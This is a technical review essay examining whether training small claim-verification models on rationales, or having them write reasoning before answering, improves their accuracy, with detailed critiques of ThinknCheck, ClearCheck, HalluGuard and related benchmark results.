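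A score of 57.5% is very low for a label-only verifier with this much relevant training data. In the researchers' results table, AlignScore, an older label-only verifier with about a third as many parameters, scores 70.4%. The three models in *MiniCheck* score between 72.6% and 74.7%. In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten label-only verifiers with under a billion parameters and got averages from 69.8% to 77.2%, although they tuned the cutoff for each dataset.

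All of these models are smaller than Gemma 3 1B. Most had never trained on examples from the benchmark, whereas the label-only version of ThinknCheck was trained on about 19,300 of them, drawn from the same datasets as the test. That should have given it an advantage, but it finished about 13 points behind AlignScore.

The comparison is imperfect because AlignScore learned from 4.7 million examples, and several of the others use classification models, which Lei and colleagues suggest may suit the task better than text-generating models. Compressing Gemma to 4 bits may also have reduced its accuracy. But MiniCheck-FT5 also uses a text-generating model and reached 74.7% with 35,000 examples, so it would be surprising if Gemma could learn almost nothing from 19,300.

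#### The SciFact result

The 21.7% on SciFact is stronger evidence of a fault. A verifier that knows nothing about science should score around 50%, whether it guesses at random or gives the same answer every time. To score 21.7% with valid answers, it has to be wrong far more often than right on at least one of the two kinds of claim. Swapping those YES and NO answers would raise its score to 78.3%, well above ThinknCheck's.

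The score may be this low because many outputs contained no usable verdict and were counted as wrong. If the usable answers were no better than chance, about 57% of the outputs would have to be unusable. But the same verifier scored 49.4% on GSMClaims, so if it was guessing there, nearly all its outputs must have been usable. The cause could therefore also be a mix-up in the SciFact labels or the scoring code, though it would have to affect this version and not ThinknCheck.

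Whatever the cause, the result can't show that reasoning drives generalisation, because a lack of reasoning might lower a verifier's score to chance but wouldn't lower it below chance, to 21.7%.

#### A lean towards YES

Another possible cause is the mix of labels. Rao and colleagues don't state the share of supported claims in the filtered training data, but the weights from their reinforcement learning reveal it. They gave a weight of 0.6356 to YES and 2.3435 to NO. A standard formula for such weights is one divided by twice the label's share, so the shares would be:

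share of YES = 1 ÷ (2 × 0.6356) = 78.7%

share of NO = 1 ÷ (2 × 2.3435) = 21.3%

The two add up to 100%, which suggests they used this formula. A model trained only on labels can get a fairly low loss on such data by giving YES a probability of about 79% whatever the claim. A constant YES would score 50%, so 57.5% would fit a partial collapse, for example a verifier that passes 95% of supported claims and flags only 20% of unsupported ones.

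A model can also learn something useful about the claims and still answer YES too often. Balanced accuracy gives each unsupported claim in this mix 3.7 times the weight of a supported one, so a verifier with accurate probabilities should flag a claim whenever the probability of NO exceeds 21%. If it flags only claims for which NO is more likely than YES, it misses every unsupported claim whose probability of NO is between 21% and 50%.

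A misplaced cutoff can greatly lower a verifier's score. In one experiment in *MiniCheck*, a label-only model scored 59.9% with the usual cutoff and, without any retraining, 69.1% with a cutoff tuned for each dataset. The lower score is close to that of ThinknCheck's label-only version.

ThinknCheck was trained on the same lopsided labels, so they can't be the whole explanation. They may have hurt ThinknCheck less because it writes an argument before its verdict, and most of its training tokens were about the content of the document.

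#### Random sampling of the verdict

The sampling settings may have lowered the label-only score further. Rao and colleagues used the settings recommended for Gemma 3, including a temperature of 1.0. At this temperature, the model draws its answer at random in proportion to the probabilities, instead of always giving the most probable one. The resulting variety is useful in a chatbot but not in a verifier.

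Suppose a label-only verifier is 75% confident in its preferred answer on every claim, and that this answer is right 75% of the time, on supported and unsupported claims alike. If it always gives its preferred answer, its balanced accuracy is 75%. With random sampling, it gives the preferred answer on only three quarters of the claims and the opposite answer on the rest. It is then right when it gives a correct preferred answer, or when it happens to abandon a wrong one:

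0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

Sampling lowers the verifier's accuracy by 12.5 points, although the probabilities it assigns are unchanged. If a verifier assigns 75% probability to its preferred answer on every claim, sampling halves its margin above chance. Such a verifier that scored 57.5% with sampling would therefore score 65% if it always gave its preferred answer.

The researchers also set top-p to 0.95, which drops unlikely answers before the draw. It removes the opposite answer only when the model is at least 95% confident, so it doesn't help in this example.

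ThinknCheck's outputs were sampled in the same way, which could have lowered its accuracy too. An unlucky word in a rationale can lead to a wrong conclusion. But once the rationale has concluded that the document contradicts the claim, the model probably gives NO a probability above 95%, and top-p sampling then excludes YES. The label-only version has no rationale to settle the answer first, so its whole decision depends on a single draw.

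The real confidences are unknown, so nobody can say how many points sampling took off the score. Sampling also affected the untrained model, which used the same settings, so its 55.7% may be too low as well. Sampling can't explain a score below chance on SciFact, because random answers pull a score towards 50%.

#### Which tokens did the training cover?

A more speculative explanation is the way the loss was computed. The appendix shows each training example as one continuous text containing the instructions, document, claim and answer. Rao and colleagues do not say whether they computed the loss on the answer alone or on the whole text, and common training software allows either.

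Suppose the loss covered the whole text, and the document and instructions came to 600 tokens. In the label-only version, the verdict would then be one token out of 601, or less than 0.2% of the loss. Nearly all of the training would have taught the model to predict the documents. With a 120-token rationale, about 17% of the loss would fall on the rationale and verdict, so ThinknCheck would still have received plenty of training on the task.

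This would explain why the label-only version scored hardly better than the untrained model. It would also make the comparison unfair despite the identical settings, because the same setting would severely harm the label-only version and barely affect the one trained on explanations. This is only a guess, but anyone with the training code could check it in a few minutes.

#### How large is the gain likely to be?

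The gain would be 7.7 points if the label-only version had matched AlignScore's 70.4%, and 3.4 points if it had matched MiniCheck-FT5's 74.7%. A gain of about three to eight points therefore seems more plausible than 20.6, although this is a rough estimate based on other models and other training data.

### The comparison with MiniCheck-7B

The claim that ThinknCheck beats a model with seven times as many parameters doesn't depend on the label-only version, but it has other problems. ThinknCheck's training examples come from the development set of LLM-AggreFact, which covers the same datasets as the test set. According to the benchmark's maintainers, the systems on its leaderboard were tested zero-shot, without tuning to the benchmark.

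Ye and colleagues give a rough idea of how much those examples help. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, an even smaller model, on a teacher's rationales for examples from two benchmarks, and its score on LLM-AggreFact rose from 56.3% to 71.3%. When they left out the examples derived from LLM-AggreFact, the score was only 62.1%. The benchmark's own development data therefore added about nine points, far more than the 0.7 points that separate ThinknCheck from MiniCheck-7B.

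Ye and colleagues write that MiniCheck's developers also used the development set to prepare their training data. But in *MiniCheck*, Tang and colleagues describe training data that combines synthetic examples with ANLI. They say they avoided tuning on the benchmark so that the verifier would work on new tasks without adjustment.

Training on a development set is legitimate, and a company with its own labelled examples should train on them too. Because ThinknCheck was trained this way, its 78.1% measures performance on familiar kinds of text, while MiniCheck-7B's 77.4% is closer to what a user could expect on unfamiliar kinds.

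The two scores may be different kinds of average. Rao and colleagues give the formula for a single set of claims and don't mention the leaderboard's averaging over datasets. If they pooled all 29,300 claims, pooling alone could have moved the score by several points, as it did for Jev. This might help explain how ThinknCheck-Science got 79.2%, which would put it second on the November 2026 leaderboard, among models with 27 billion parameters. It would not explain the gap between ThinknCheck and its label-only version, since both were presumably scored the same way.

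The SciFact comparison looks worse. Rao and colleagues report exactly 50.0% for MiniCheck-7B, the score of a verifier that gives the same answer to every claim. Seo and colleagues tested the same model on 90 SciFact claims and measured a macro F1 of 88.7%, or 89.8% after they corrected some labels and removed an ambiguous claim. Macro F1 is the average of two scores, one for each verdict. Each score combines the share of claims deserving that verdict that the verifier finds with how often it is right when it gives that verdict. On a set with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, like this one, macro F1 is usually close to balanced accuracy.

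Their sample is small and probably easier than the full set, because they had first removed claims that were unverifiable or copied from the document, but the filtering can't account for the difference. When they ran the same filters on 100 random SciFact claims, 71 were left. If MiniCheck-7B got 88.7% of those right and the other 29 wrong, it would still be right on 63% of the 100 claims.

Something most likely went wrong when Rao and colleagues ran MiniCheck-7B on SciFact, perhaps in the input format or label conversion. If its true score is near 89%, ThinknCheck's 64.7% is more than 20 points lower, and the reported advantage on unfamiliar material disappears. The paper compares three verifiers on SciFact without SciFact training, and two of the scores are hard to believe, so relying on the third would be unwise.

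### Which reruns would settle it?

Without any new training, Rao and colleagues could count how often the label-only version answered YES, answered NO or gave no usable verdict, separately for supported and unsupported claims. Those counts would show whether it had collapsed to answering YES or had a problem with the format. On SciFact, they would also show where the 21.7% came from.

They could then rerun both versions, choosing the most probable token at every step instead of drawing one at random. For the label-only version, they could do better still by recording the probability of YES for each claim and choosing a cutoff on the development examples they held back. If its score rose from 57.5% to around 70%, that would mean the model had learned the task but the answer settings had lowered its score. Rerunning ThinknCheck would show whether sampling had lowered its score.

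If the score stays below 60%, the training is the next possible cause to check. A fair label-only version would compute the loss on the verdict alone. Its learning rate and number of passes would be tuned separately, since the best settings for a one-word answer may differ from those for a rationale. It could also be trained on equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. Training each version three or more times would show how much of any remaining gap is due to chance. With a one-billion-parameter model and 19,300 examples, this is a small job for a single graphics processor.

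The simplest test for SciFact is to run MiniCheck-7B on the same claims, using the code its developers released, and compare its answers with those in the original experiment.

It would be remarkable if a label-only version still scored below 60% after all this, because it would mean that a small generative model can learn almost nothing about verification from 19,300 verdicts but learn it well from the same verdicts with reasons attached. A label-only score in the low seventies is more likely, which would leave a gain of several points to divide between learning from the rationales and writing them out.

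## What do better-matched comparisons of the two kinds of training show?

In the best-matched comparison, ClearCheck, training on rationales added about three points, and having the model write out its reasoning when checking claims added nothing. Seo and colleagues trained the same model on the same claims with and without rationales, then tested the rationale-trained version with and without written reasoning. This separates the two effects, which are combined in the 20.6-point gap that Rao and colleagues measured.

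### How ClearCheck learned

ClearCheck starts from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Its training data combine 57,000 examples from ANLI with 25,200 that Seo and colleagues made themselves. They had noticed that MiniCheck-7B did badly on multi-hop claims, which a verifier can check only by combining several facts, so they built more of them:

1. A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, extracted a fact from a Wikipedia article. From the article on computers, it might take the fact that computers execute programs.
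2. It asked a question about that fact, such as what a computer program is, and answered it from another article: a program is a set of instructions in a programming language.
3. Repeating this gave a list of facts, each tied to the articles that support it. The model then wrote a claim based on the list. For these two facts, it might be "Computers can carry out instructions written in a programming language."
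4. To make an unsupported example, the researchers removed some of the articles or changed a detail in the claim.

Llama 3.1 405B was also the teacher, generating the direct and reasoned answers for the multi-task loss. For comparison, Seo and colleagues trained another version on the direct answers alone.

The test set, ClearFacts, has 1,590 claims, of which 897 are supported and 693 are not. Seo and colleagues report macro F1 and a separate F1 score for each verdict. The last two columns below give the approximate number of errors of each kind that each verifier made, calculated here from those scores and the claim counts.

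| Training | Use | Macro F1 | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | Direct mode | 80.9 | about 137 | about 162 |
| Direct and reasoned answers | Direct mode | 83.8 | about 109 | about 146 |
| Direct and reasoned answers | Reasoning mode | 83.8 | about 118 | about 136 |

The top two rows differ only in training, and the gain is 2.9 points. The bottom two rows show the same verifier in its two modes, with equal scores. Seo and colleagues also conclude that the mode does not affect accuracy, although they value the written reasoning because a person can read it and spot mistakes.

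The miss rate is more informative than the overall score when the main goal is to catch unsupported claims. Training on rationales cut the share of unsupported claims that the verifier missed by about a fifth, from 20% to 16%. False alarms also fell, so the improvement did not come just from flagging more claims. In reasoning mode, the rationale-trained verifier missed about nine more unsupported claims and raised about ten fewer false alarms than in direct mode, a difference that chance could easily produce.

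### Could the three points be luck?

With 1,590 claims, a single score near 84% has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The uncertainty in the gap between two verifiers depends on how often they disagree, because claims on which they give the same verdict can't favour either one. If they disagree on a share d of n claims and the gap is g, the standard error of the gap is:

standard error = √((d − g²) ÷ n)

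Seo and colleagues don't report how often the two versions of ClearCheck disagreed, but they do report that two large models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 85.3% of ClearFacts. If the two versions disagreed at a similar rate, roughly 15%, the gap between them would be three times the standard error of one point. Luck in the choice of test claims is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

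Luck in training is harder to rule out because there is only one score for each version. The two versions also differ in more than the rationales, because the multi-task version is trained on two answers to every example. It therefore gets more training text and is trained on each claim's verdict twice as often. Both versions made two passes over the data at a low learning rate, and the label-only version may have needed more because it learns from only a few tokens per example. Training it for four passes would be an easy check.

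The teacher's verdicts may also have differed, because Llama 3.1 405B produced the direct and the reasoned answers separately, and Seo and colleagues describe no filter that compares either set with the original labels. If the teacher was right more often when it reasoned, the multi-task version had more accurate verdicts as well as rationales, and some of the gain would come from the verdicts.

Even a gain in a fair comparison wouldn't prove that the content of the rationales matters. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, classifiers also improved when trained with random words in place of explanations, and Seo and colleagues did not test meaningless or mismatched rationales.

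A repeat of the main training started from a different model, InternLM 2.5 7B, which is also the base of MiniCheck-7B. The resulting verifier scored 82.8 in direct mode and 81.9 in reasoning mode, so again there was no sign that writing out the reasoning helped. MiniCheck-7B scored 81.2. The new verifier's 1.6-point lead in direct mode is weak evidence that training on rationales helps, because the two verifiers also learned from different examples.

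### Did the multi-hop examples need rationales?

Seo and colleagues trained one more version, on ANLI alone with both kinds of answer. Together with the other results in direct mode, it nearly completes a two-by-two table:

| Training examples | Direct answers only | Direct and reasoned answers |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | not tested | 81.1 |
| ANLI and multi-hop | 80.9 | 83.8 |

The multi-hop examples added 2.7 points when training included rationales. The larger training set without rationales did no better than ANLI with rationales. Multi-hop examples may help only if the model also sees how the facts fit together, because a bare "No" doesn't show which of several facts is missing.

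But the interpretation depends on the missing score for training on ANLI with direct answers only. If that score were 79, the multi-hop examples would have added about two points without any rationales. If it were 81, they would have added nothing, and rationales would have been useful only on the multi-hop examples. Getting this score would take one more training run. A run on the full set took about five hours on eight graphics processors.

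The results by type of claim give some idea of where ClearCheck improves on MiniCheck-7B. Claims in Hover combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and claims in CoverBench are about complicated sources such as financial tables. The scores are macro F1.

| Source of the claims | Claims | MiniCheck-7B | ClearCheck, direct mode | ClearCheck, reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact datasets | about 980 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 87.1 |
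| Hover | 281 | 76.8 | 83.9 | 84.3 |
| CoverBench | 238 | 60.0 | 69.0 | 67.9 |

ClearCheck's advantage over a label-only model comes almost entirely from Hover and CoverBench. The two models perform almost equally well on LLM-AggreFact, whose ordinary summaries and chatbot answers are closer to what most verifiers check in practice.

If written reasoning helps by letting the model work through intermediate steps, reasoning mode should score higher on Hover and CoverBench. It scores 0.4 points higher on Hover and 1.1 points lower on CoverBench. The two sets have too few claims to rule out a benefit of two or three points, but a large benefit is unlikely.

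Seo and colleagues don't give this breakdown for the version trained only on direct answers, so their results don't show whether the 2.9-point gain from rationales also came mainly from multi-hop claims.

### How much can label errors move a score?

Seo and colleagues built ClearFacts by checking the labels of 1,749 claims, correcting the 6.7% that were mislabelled, and moving the 9.1% that were ambiguous into a separate set called GrayFacts.

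One of the ambiguous claims is that the betting company Paddy Power apologised for a tweet. In the article, a spokesperson says, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant." A reader could reasonably count this as an apology or not. In other cases the document was incomplete, the claim depended on outside knowledge, or a number was slightly rounded. Five of the researchers served as annotators, and in their first pass they agreed on only 52.4% of the difficult cases.

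Correcting these errors changed the verifiers' ranking. Before the cleaning, MiniCheck-7B ranked second of nine with 73.4, just ahead of o1 with 72.7. Afterwards, MiniCheck-7B ranked fifth with 81.2, while o1 scored 85.4. The gap between them shifted by almost five points, considerably more than the gain from rationales.

It doesn't follow that label errors explain ClearCheck's gain. Suppose the wrong labels were unrelated to which of two verifiers was right. Each wrong label would then count against the better verifier as often as a right one counts for it, and ambiguous claims would favour neither. Of the 1,749 claims, 1,473 had correct labels and 117 had wrong ones, so a true gap of 2.9 points would appear on the original labels as:

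2.9 × (1,473 − 117) ÷ 1,749 = 2.2 points

The measured gap on the original labels was 2.1 points, almost exactly what this calculation predicts. The same calculation predicts that o1 would lead MiniCheck-7B by 3.3 points, but o1 was 0.7 points behind.

Label errors therefore seem to distort a comparison much more when the verifiers are very different. The cleaning may contribute to this. It could find a wrong label only if one of four large models disagreed with the label and gave a convincing argument, so it mostly removed errors that had lowered large models' scores. Wrong labels that all four models agreed with remain. One of the four was Llama 3.1 405B, ClearCheck's teacher. Its involvement could have favoured the version trained on its reasoning, but the 2.1-point difference on the original labels gives no sign of this.

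Comparisons across papers are even riskier. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists ClearCheck at 80.1 on the cleaned LLM-AggreFact claims, well below FaithLens, a newer verifier that scores 86.4. But Seo and colleagues' own figures for ClearCheck on the same eleven datasets average about 86. This six-point difference for one verifier on nominally the same data is twice as large as the effect in question.

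The 16% rate of bad items also shouldn't be applied to LLM-AggreFact as a whole, because Seo and colleagues had already balanced the labels and discarded about 42% of the candidate claims, such as "The band will be inducted anyway", as impossible to check in isolation.

### A comparison without documents

Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report another controlled test of rationales in direct mode in *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*. Their method, RATE-FT, trains a model to judge whether a claim is true using only its existing knowledge, without any document. This task differs from claim verification, but the experiment isolates the effect of rationales unusually well.

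The researchers had Llama 3 8B write long answers and split them into separate claims. The model then searched Google for each claim and reasoned about whether the results supported it. Its conclusions became the labels, and its reasoning became the rationales. During training, the label comes before the rationale, so the finished detector can run in direct mode.

RATE-FT also adds a question-answering task. For a claim about the year a building opened, for example, the model would learn to answer a question about that year, and the answer it trained on would be correct even if the claim was wrong. Qin and colleagues tested each addition separately, measuring balanced accuracy on two sets of claims, one covering 38 subject areas (LongFact) and the other drawn from biographies.

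| Training | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 76.1 | 78.2 |
| Labels and rationales | 77.5 | 79.4 |
| Labels and questions | 77.9 | 79.5 |
| Labels, rationales and questions | 79.6 | 80.9 |

Rationales alone added 1.4 points on LongFact and 1.2 on biographies. They added 1.7 and 1.4 points when combined with the question-answering task. Qin and colleagues chose each detector's cutoff on separate validation claims, so a badly placed cutoff is not a concern here, as it may be for the label-only version of ThinknCheck.

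The four gains are reassuringly consistent, but each is tiny. The LongFact test set is a tenth of 2,711 claims, so 1.4 points is about four claims if the set is balanced. Qin and colleagues report a significant result for RATE-FT as a whole, not for the rationales alone. RATE-FT also improved three other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, by 2.6 to 3.2 points, but they did not test the rationales separately on those models.

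The gain may not carry over to verifiers that read a document. A rationale written from search results can teach a model new facts, which is useful when it has to judge claims from memory. A verifier that is given the document already has the evidence, so it has less to learn from such a rationale.

### Results that point in different directions

Other comparisons from 2026 have produced much larger effects, but in each the two versions differ in more ways.

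The largest gain among them comes from *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to sort claims into seven categories: six types of error and "no error". A larger model had inserted the errors and justified each change, so the justifications describe errors whose type is known. The full version quotes evidence, goes through the claim sentence by sentence, and gives a justification and a corrected sentence. Its balanced accuracy was 90.9%, compared with 75.0% for a version that left out only the justification and correction.

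Training on justifications alone brought the score to 86.3%, and training on corrections alone brought it to 83.2%. Corrections therefore provided more than half of the total gain, even though a corrected sentence contains no reasoning. This fits what Wadhwa and colleagues found earlier, that a few key words can work as well as a full rationale. Perhaps any output helps if it makes the model identify the exact error.

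There are reasons to be cautious about the size of this effect. The version that gave only a category scored 20.6%, about the same as Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning, but a model properly trained on more than 15,000 labelled examples should do far better. If the researchers removed parts of the output only at test time, the low scores would mainly reflect an unfamiliar format. The same error-generating procedure also produced both the training and test claims. On six ordinary benchmarks with two verdicts, the same Llama-based verifier averaged 77.5 macro F1, below MiniCheck's 81.4, although a version based on Qwen3-8B reached 83.7.

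Yang and colleagues got the opposite result. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on RAGTruth to list the unsupported passages in an answer. The model's F1 score for detecting answers with unsupported content was 78.9 without reasoning and 67.4 for a version that reasoned first. Precision hardly changed. Nearly all of the drop came from misses, which rose from 23% to 41% of the answers with unsupported content.

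The 7-billion-parameter model wrote its own rationales, without a larger teacher, and the researchers kept those that identified every labelled passage. This filter favours easy examples, and the rationales it keeps can be no better than the small model's own reasoning. Further rounds of reinforcement learning, in which a copy of the model invented harder unsupported answers, raised the score to 74.3, still below the version without reasoning. RAG-HAT, an earlier verifier trained partly on explanations from GPT-4 Turbo, scored 78.0 on the same test. This suggests that the quality of the rationales was a large part of the problem, although RAG-HAT's training also differed in other ways.

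The label-only training targets also marked the exact unsupported passages, so they already contained much of what a rationale would add to a yes-or-no label. Most label-only verifiers lack this advantage.

*Fine-Tuned Thoughts* (2025), a paper on monitoring industrial equipment rather than verifying claims, reports that removing rationales lowered the performance of Llama 3.1 8B by 5.2% but slightly improved that of Ministral 8B. A result from one starting model may therefore not hold for another of the same size. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) reports a benefit from reasoning when the training data is held fixed, but its models check answers to science questions. *HalluGuard* (2025) attributes part of the accuracy of a four-billion-parameter verifier to reasoning traces.

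### Training in reasoning mode, answering in direct mode

In *From Detection to Diagnosis*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) did not train a label-only version for comparison, so their experiment can't measure the value of rationales. It does show that training a model in reasoning mode can improve its direct answers.

The experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a model whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Given a document, a question and an answer, the model had to produce a verdict, an explanation, a list of the unsupported sentences and a corrected answer. The reward depended on the format, the verdict and the location of the unsupported sentences, but not on the content of the explanation. The table gives the average macro F1 over seven test sets.

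| Qwen3-4B | Direct mode | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.9 | 76.7 |
| After training | 70.1 | 79.7 |

All of the training was in reasoning mode, yet direct mode improved by 5.2 points, more than reasoning mode did. The model evidently learned something about the task that it could use without writing out its reasoning. Training on the 18,453 verdicts alone might have produced the same gain, but the experiment did not test this.

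Unlike ClearCheck, this verifier did much better in reasoning mode than in direct mode, by 9.5 points after training. About three quarters of that difference came from two of the seven test sets. On FinanceBench, which involves financial calculations, it scored 57.8 in direct mode and 84.5 in reasoning mode. On DROP, which involves counting and arithmetic over a passage, it scored 50.9 and 74.4. On a set of medical questions, direct mode was ahead by about three points.

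### The comparisons side by side

The table below includes only experiments that scored one version trained with rationales and another trained without them. Most of the versions without rationales learned only to give a verdict. Yang and colleagues' version lists the unsupported passages instead, and Bai and colleagues' version still quotes evidence and goes through the claim sentence by sentence before answering. Measures and test sets differ between rows, so only scores in the same row can be compared.

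| Source | Starting model | Training data | Without rationales | With rationales | Mode after rationale training | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 82,200 ANLI and multi-hop examples | 80.9 | 83.8 | Direct | Macro F1 |
| Seo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | The same | 80.9 | 83.8 | Reasoning | Macro F1 |
| Qin and colleagues, LongFact | Llama 3 8B | About 1,900 claims, no documents | 76.1 | 77.5 | Direct | Balanced accuracy |
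| Qin and colleagues, biographies | Llama 3 8B | Claims from biographies, no documents | 78.2 | 79.4 | Direct | Balanced accuracy |
| Rao and colleagues | Gemma 3 1B | About 19,300 LLM-AggreFact examples | 57.5 | 78.1 | Reasoning | Balanced accuracy |
| Bai and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 15,660 examples, mostly with inserted errors | 75.0 | 90.9 | Reasoning | Balanced accuracy, seven categories |
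| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | RAGTruth, with different selections for the two versions | 78.9 | 67.4 | Reasoning | F1 for unsupported answers |

When models trained with and without rationales both answer directly, the gain from rationales is between 1.2 and 2.9 points. When the model trained with rationales also writes them out, the difference ranges from a loss of 11.5 points to a gain of 20.6. Some of that spread probably reflects real differences between tasks. But these comparisons also depend on whether the small model can write a sound rationale by itself and whether the model trained without rationales works properly. The most extreme results are the ones with visible problems in these respects.

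The direct-mode results are more trustworthy, but they all come from eight-billion-parameter models, and only one of the experiments gave the verifier a document. Hsieh and colleagues' 220-million-parameter model gained six points on ANLI, which suggests that smaller models might gain more. Nobody has yet published an equally careful comparison for a document-reading verifier with one billion parameters or fewer. Verifiers of that size are the cheapest to run, and ThinknCheck's developers reported the biggest gain at that size.

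## Should a trained verifier write out its reasoning before it answers?

A trained verifier usually shouldn't write out its reasoning before it answers, provided its developers also trained it to answer directly. ClearCheck scores the same with and without written reasoning, and the scores of two IBM verifiers differ by at most half a point between the two modes. The verifiers that lose a lot of accuracy when they answer directly were trained only to reason first. Written reasoning seems to help with claims that involve counting or calculation, but it also makes a verifier assign near-certain confidence to its wrong verdicts, which is a problem for users who can tolerate only a few false alarms.

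### HalluGuard with and without reasoning

*HalluGuard* reports one of the largest benefits of written reasoning. Its verifier, a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, averages 75.7% on LLM-AggreFact in reasoning mode and 67.6% in direct mode.

Its developers started with 86,024 web pages. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote each page in one of 18 styles, such as a news article or a conversation in a meeting, and then wrote a supported or unsupported claim about it. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B each judged every claim and gave their reasoning. The developers marked the larger model's answer as "chosen" and the smaller model's as "rejected". They kept a pair only if the larger model's verdict matched the intended label and two other models both preferred its answer, which left 75,360 pairs.

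Treating the larger model's answer as the better one is crude, but it mostly matches human judgement. Two annotators compared the answers in 100 pairs without knowing which model wrote which. They agreed on 75 pairs and preferred the larger model's answer in 71 of those.

The developers trained on these pairs with ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization). Ordinary fine-tuning only makes the good answer more probable, while ORPO also makes the bad answer less probable relative to the good one. Let P be the probability the model gives to an answer, averaged over its tokens (as a geometric mean), and let the odds be P ÷ (1 − P). The loss is:

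L(ORPO) = −log P(chosen) + λ × log(1 + odds(rejected) ÷ odds(chosen))

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and the second shrinks as the odds of the chosen answer rise relative to those of the rejected one. HalluGuard uses a λ of 0.1. Suppose P is 0.6 for the chosen answer and 0.5 for the rejected one, which gives odds of 1.5 and 1. The first term is then 0.51 and the second is 0.1 × 0.51, or about 0.05, so ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about nine tenths of the loss.

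The harm from removing the second term is therefore surprising. A version trained by ordinary fine-tuning alone scored 48.1%, which is below chance, while Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode scored 73.8% before the training. The developers conclude that learning from preferences is crucial.

A more likely cause is their scoring rule. The verifier must return a record with exactly two fields, a verdict and a justification, and any other output counts as wrong even if its verdict is right. The developers acknowledge that this can underestimate performance. Under the same rule, the untrained Qwen3-0.6B scored 35.0% on average and 14.9% on RAGTruth, so low that many of its outputs were probably unusable. Ye and colleagues measured 56.3% for the same model on the same benchmark. If the fine-tuned version's usable answers were as accurate as HalluGuard's, a little over a third of its outputs would have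 to be malformed to produce the 48.1% score.

### Why the direct-mode score is not a label-only baseline

Switching off HalluGuard's reasoning lowered its score by 8.1 points to 67.6%, but this doesn't show that a verifier trained on labels alone would score the same. Every answer in HalluGuard's training data contained reasoning, so it wasn't trained to judge claims without it. The HalluGuard paper also doesn't report how Qwen3-4B scored without reasoning before this training, so 67.6% could be an improvement or a decline.

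The scoring rule may also have contributed to the drop. If 11% of the direct answers were malformed and the rest were as accurate as in reasoning mode, the malformed answers alone would explain it.

Qwen3 may also keep reasoning when its reasoning mode is switched off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B, a larger model from the same family, on competition mathematics and found that it wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per answer with reasoning off, compared with 11,394 with reasoning on. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) likewise describes the reasoning-off mode of such models as a softened form of thinking. If HalluGuard wrote stray reasoning before its record, the scoring rule would count the answer as wrong.

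A stronger way to prevent reasoning is to write the beginning of the answer for the model, so that the next token has to be the verdict. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) treats this and the switch as different kinds of intervention. HalluGuard's "direct mode" uses only the switch, so it differs from the direct mode of researchers who supply the beginning of the answer.

### Granite Guardian, which has both modes built in

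IBM's Granite Guardian models check text for several problems, including claims that a document doesn't support. The two latest versions each have eight billion parameters and a separate instruction for each mode. The table gives their balanced accuracy, as reported in IBM's April 2026 documentation, *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*.

| Test | 3.3, direct | 3.3, reasoning | 4.1, direct | 4.1, reasoning |
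|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact average | 76.1 | 76.5 | 76.0 | 76.4 |
| RAGTruth alone | 83.1 | 82.1 | 83.4 | 84.1 |
| WiCE alone | 72.0 | 77.3 | 78.3 | 76.7 |
| Calls to outside tools | 74 | 71 | 79 | 78 |
| Following several instructions at once | 45.8 | 40.4 | 84.4 | 82.7 |

On LLM-AggreFact, reasoning adds 0.4 points in both versions. On WiCE, a set of Wikipedia claims, reasoning scores higher in version 3.3, but direct mode scores higher in version 4.1. On the last two tests, which don't involve checking claims against a document, direct mode scores higher in both versions.

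The RAGTruth scores are the most useful for interpreting HalluGuard, which scores 21.8 points lower on that dataset when it answers directly than when it reasons first. Without reasoning, Granite Guardian scores 83% and the label-only MiniCheck-7B scores 84.0%, the same as HalluGuard with reasoning. A small verifier evidently doesn't need written reasoning for these claims. HalluGuard has only half as many parameters, which could explain some of its loss, but most of it is more plausibly due to format errors and a lack of practice at answering directly.

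### Most of HalluGuard's flags are false alarms

Average accuracy is also the wrong measure for many uses. *HalluGuard* gives the full counts for RAGTruth in reasoning mode:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 984 | 282 |
| Supported claims | 1,396 | 13,649 |

HalluGuard caught 78% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 9% of the supported ones. Because there were about twelve supported claims for every unsupported one, 1,396 of its 2,380 flags (59%) were false alarms. If the flags triggered automatic rewrites, most of those rewrites would be of good answers.

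Raising the cutoff reduces false alarms, because the verifier then flags only the claims it is most confident are unsupported. A cutoff that limits false alarms to 1% of the supported claims would reduce them from 1,396 to about 150. The verifier would also catch fewer unsupported claims, and how many fewer depends on how well its confidence separates correct flags from false alarms.

### Lynx and the 1% test

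In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), most of them at Apple, tested how written reasoning affects this trade-off when models detect unsupported answers and unsafe text. They compared results with and without written reasoning in general-purpose models with one to 32 billion parameters, in large models built for reasoning, and in three models fine-tuned on rationales. Two of these three are versions of Lynx, an open verifier from Patronus AI.

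*Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) describes a verifier trained on only 2,400 examples, each with a document, a question and an answer. GPT-4o made the unsupported examples by slightly changing correct answers. It also wrote the rationales, with access to the label and the exact change. The verifier learned to write its reasoning as bullet points, followed by PASS or FAIL. Training took three passes through the examples in batches of 256, or about 28 updates.

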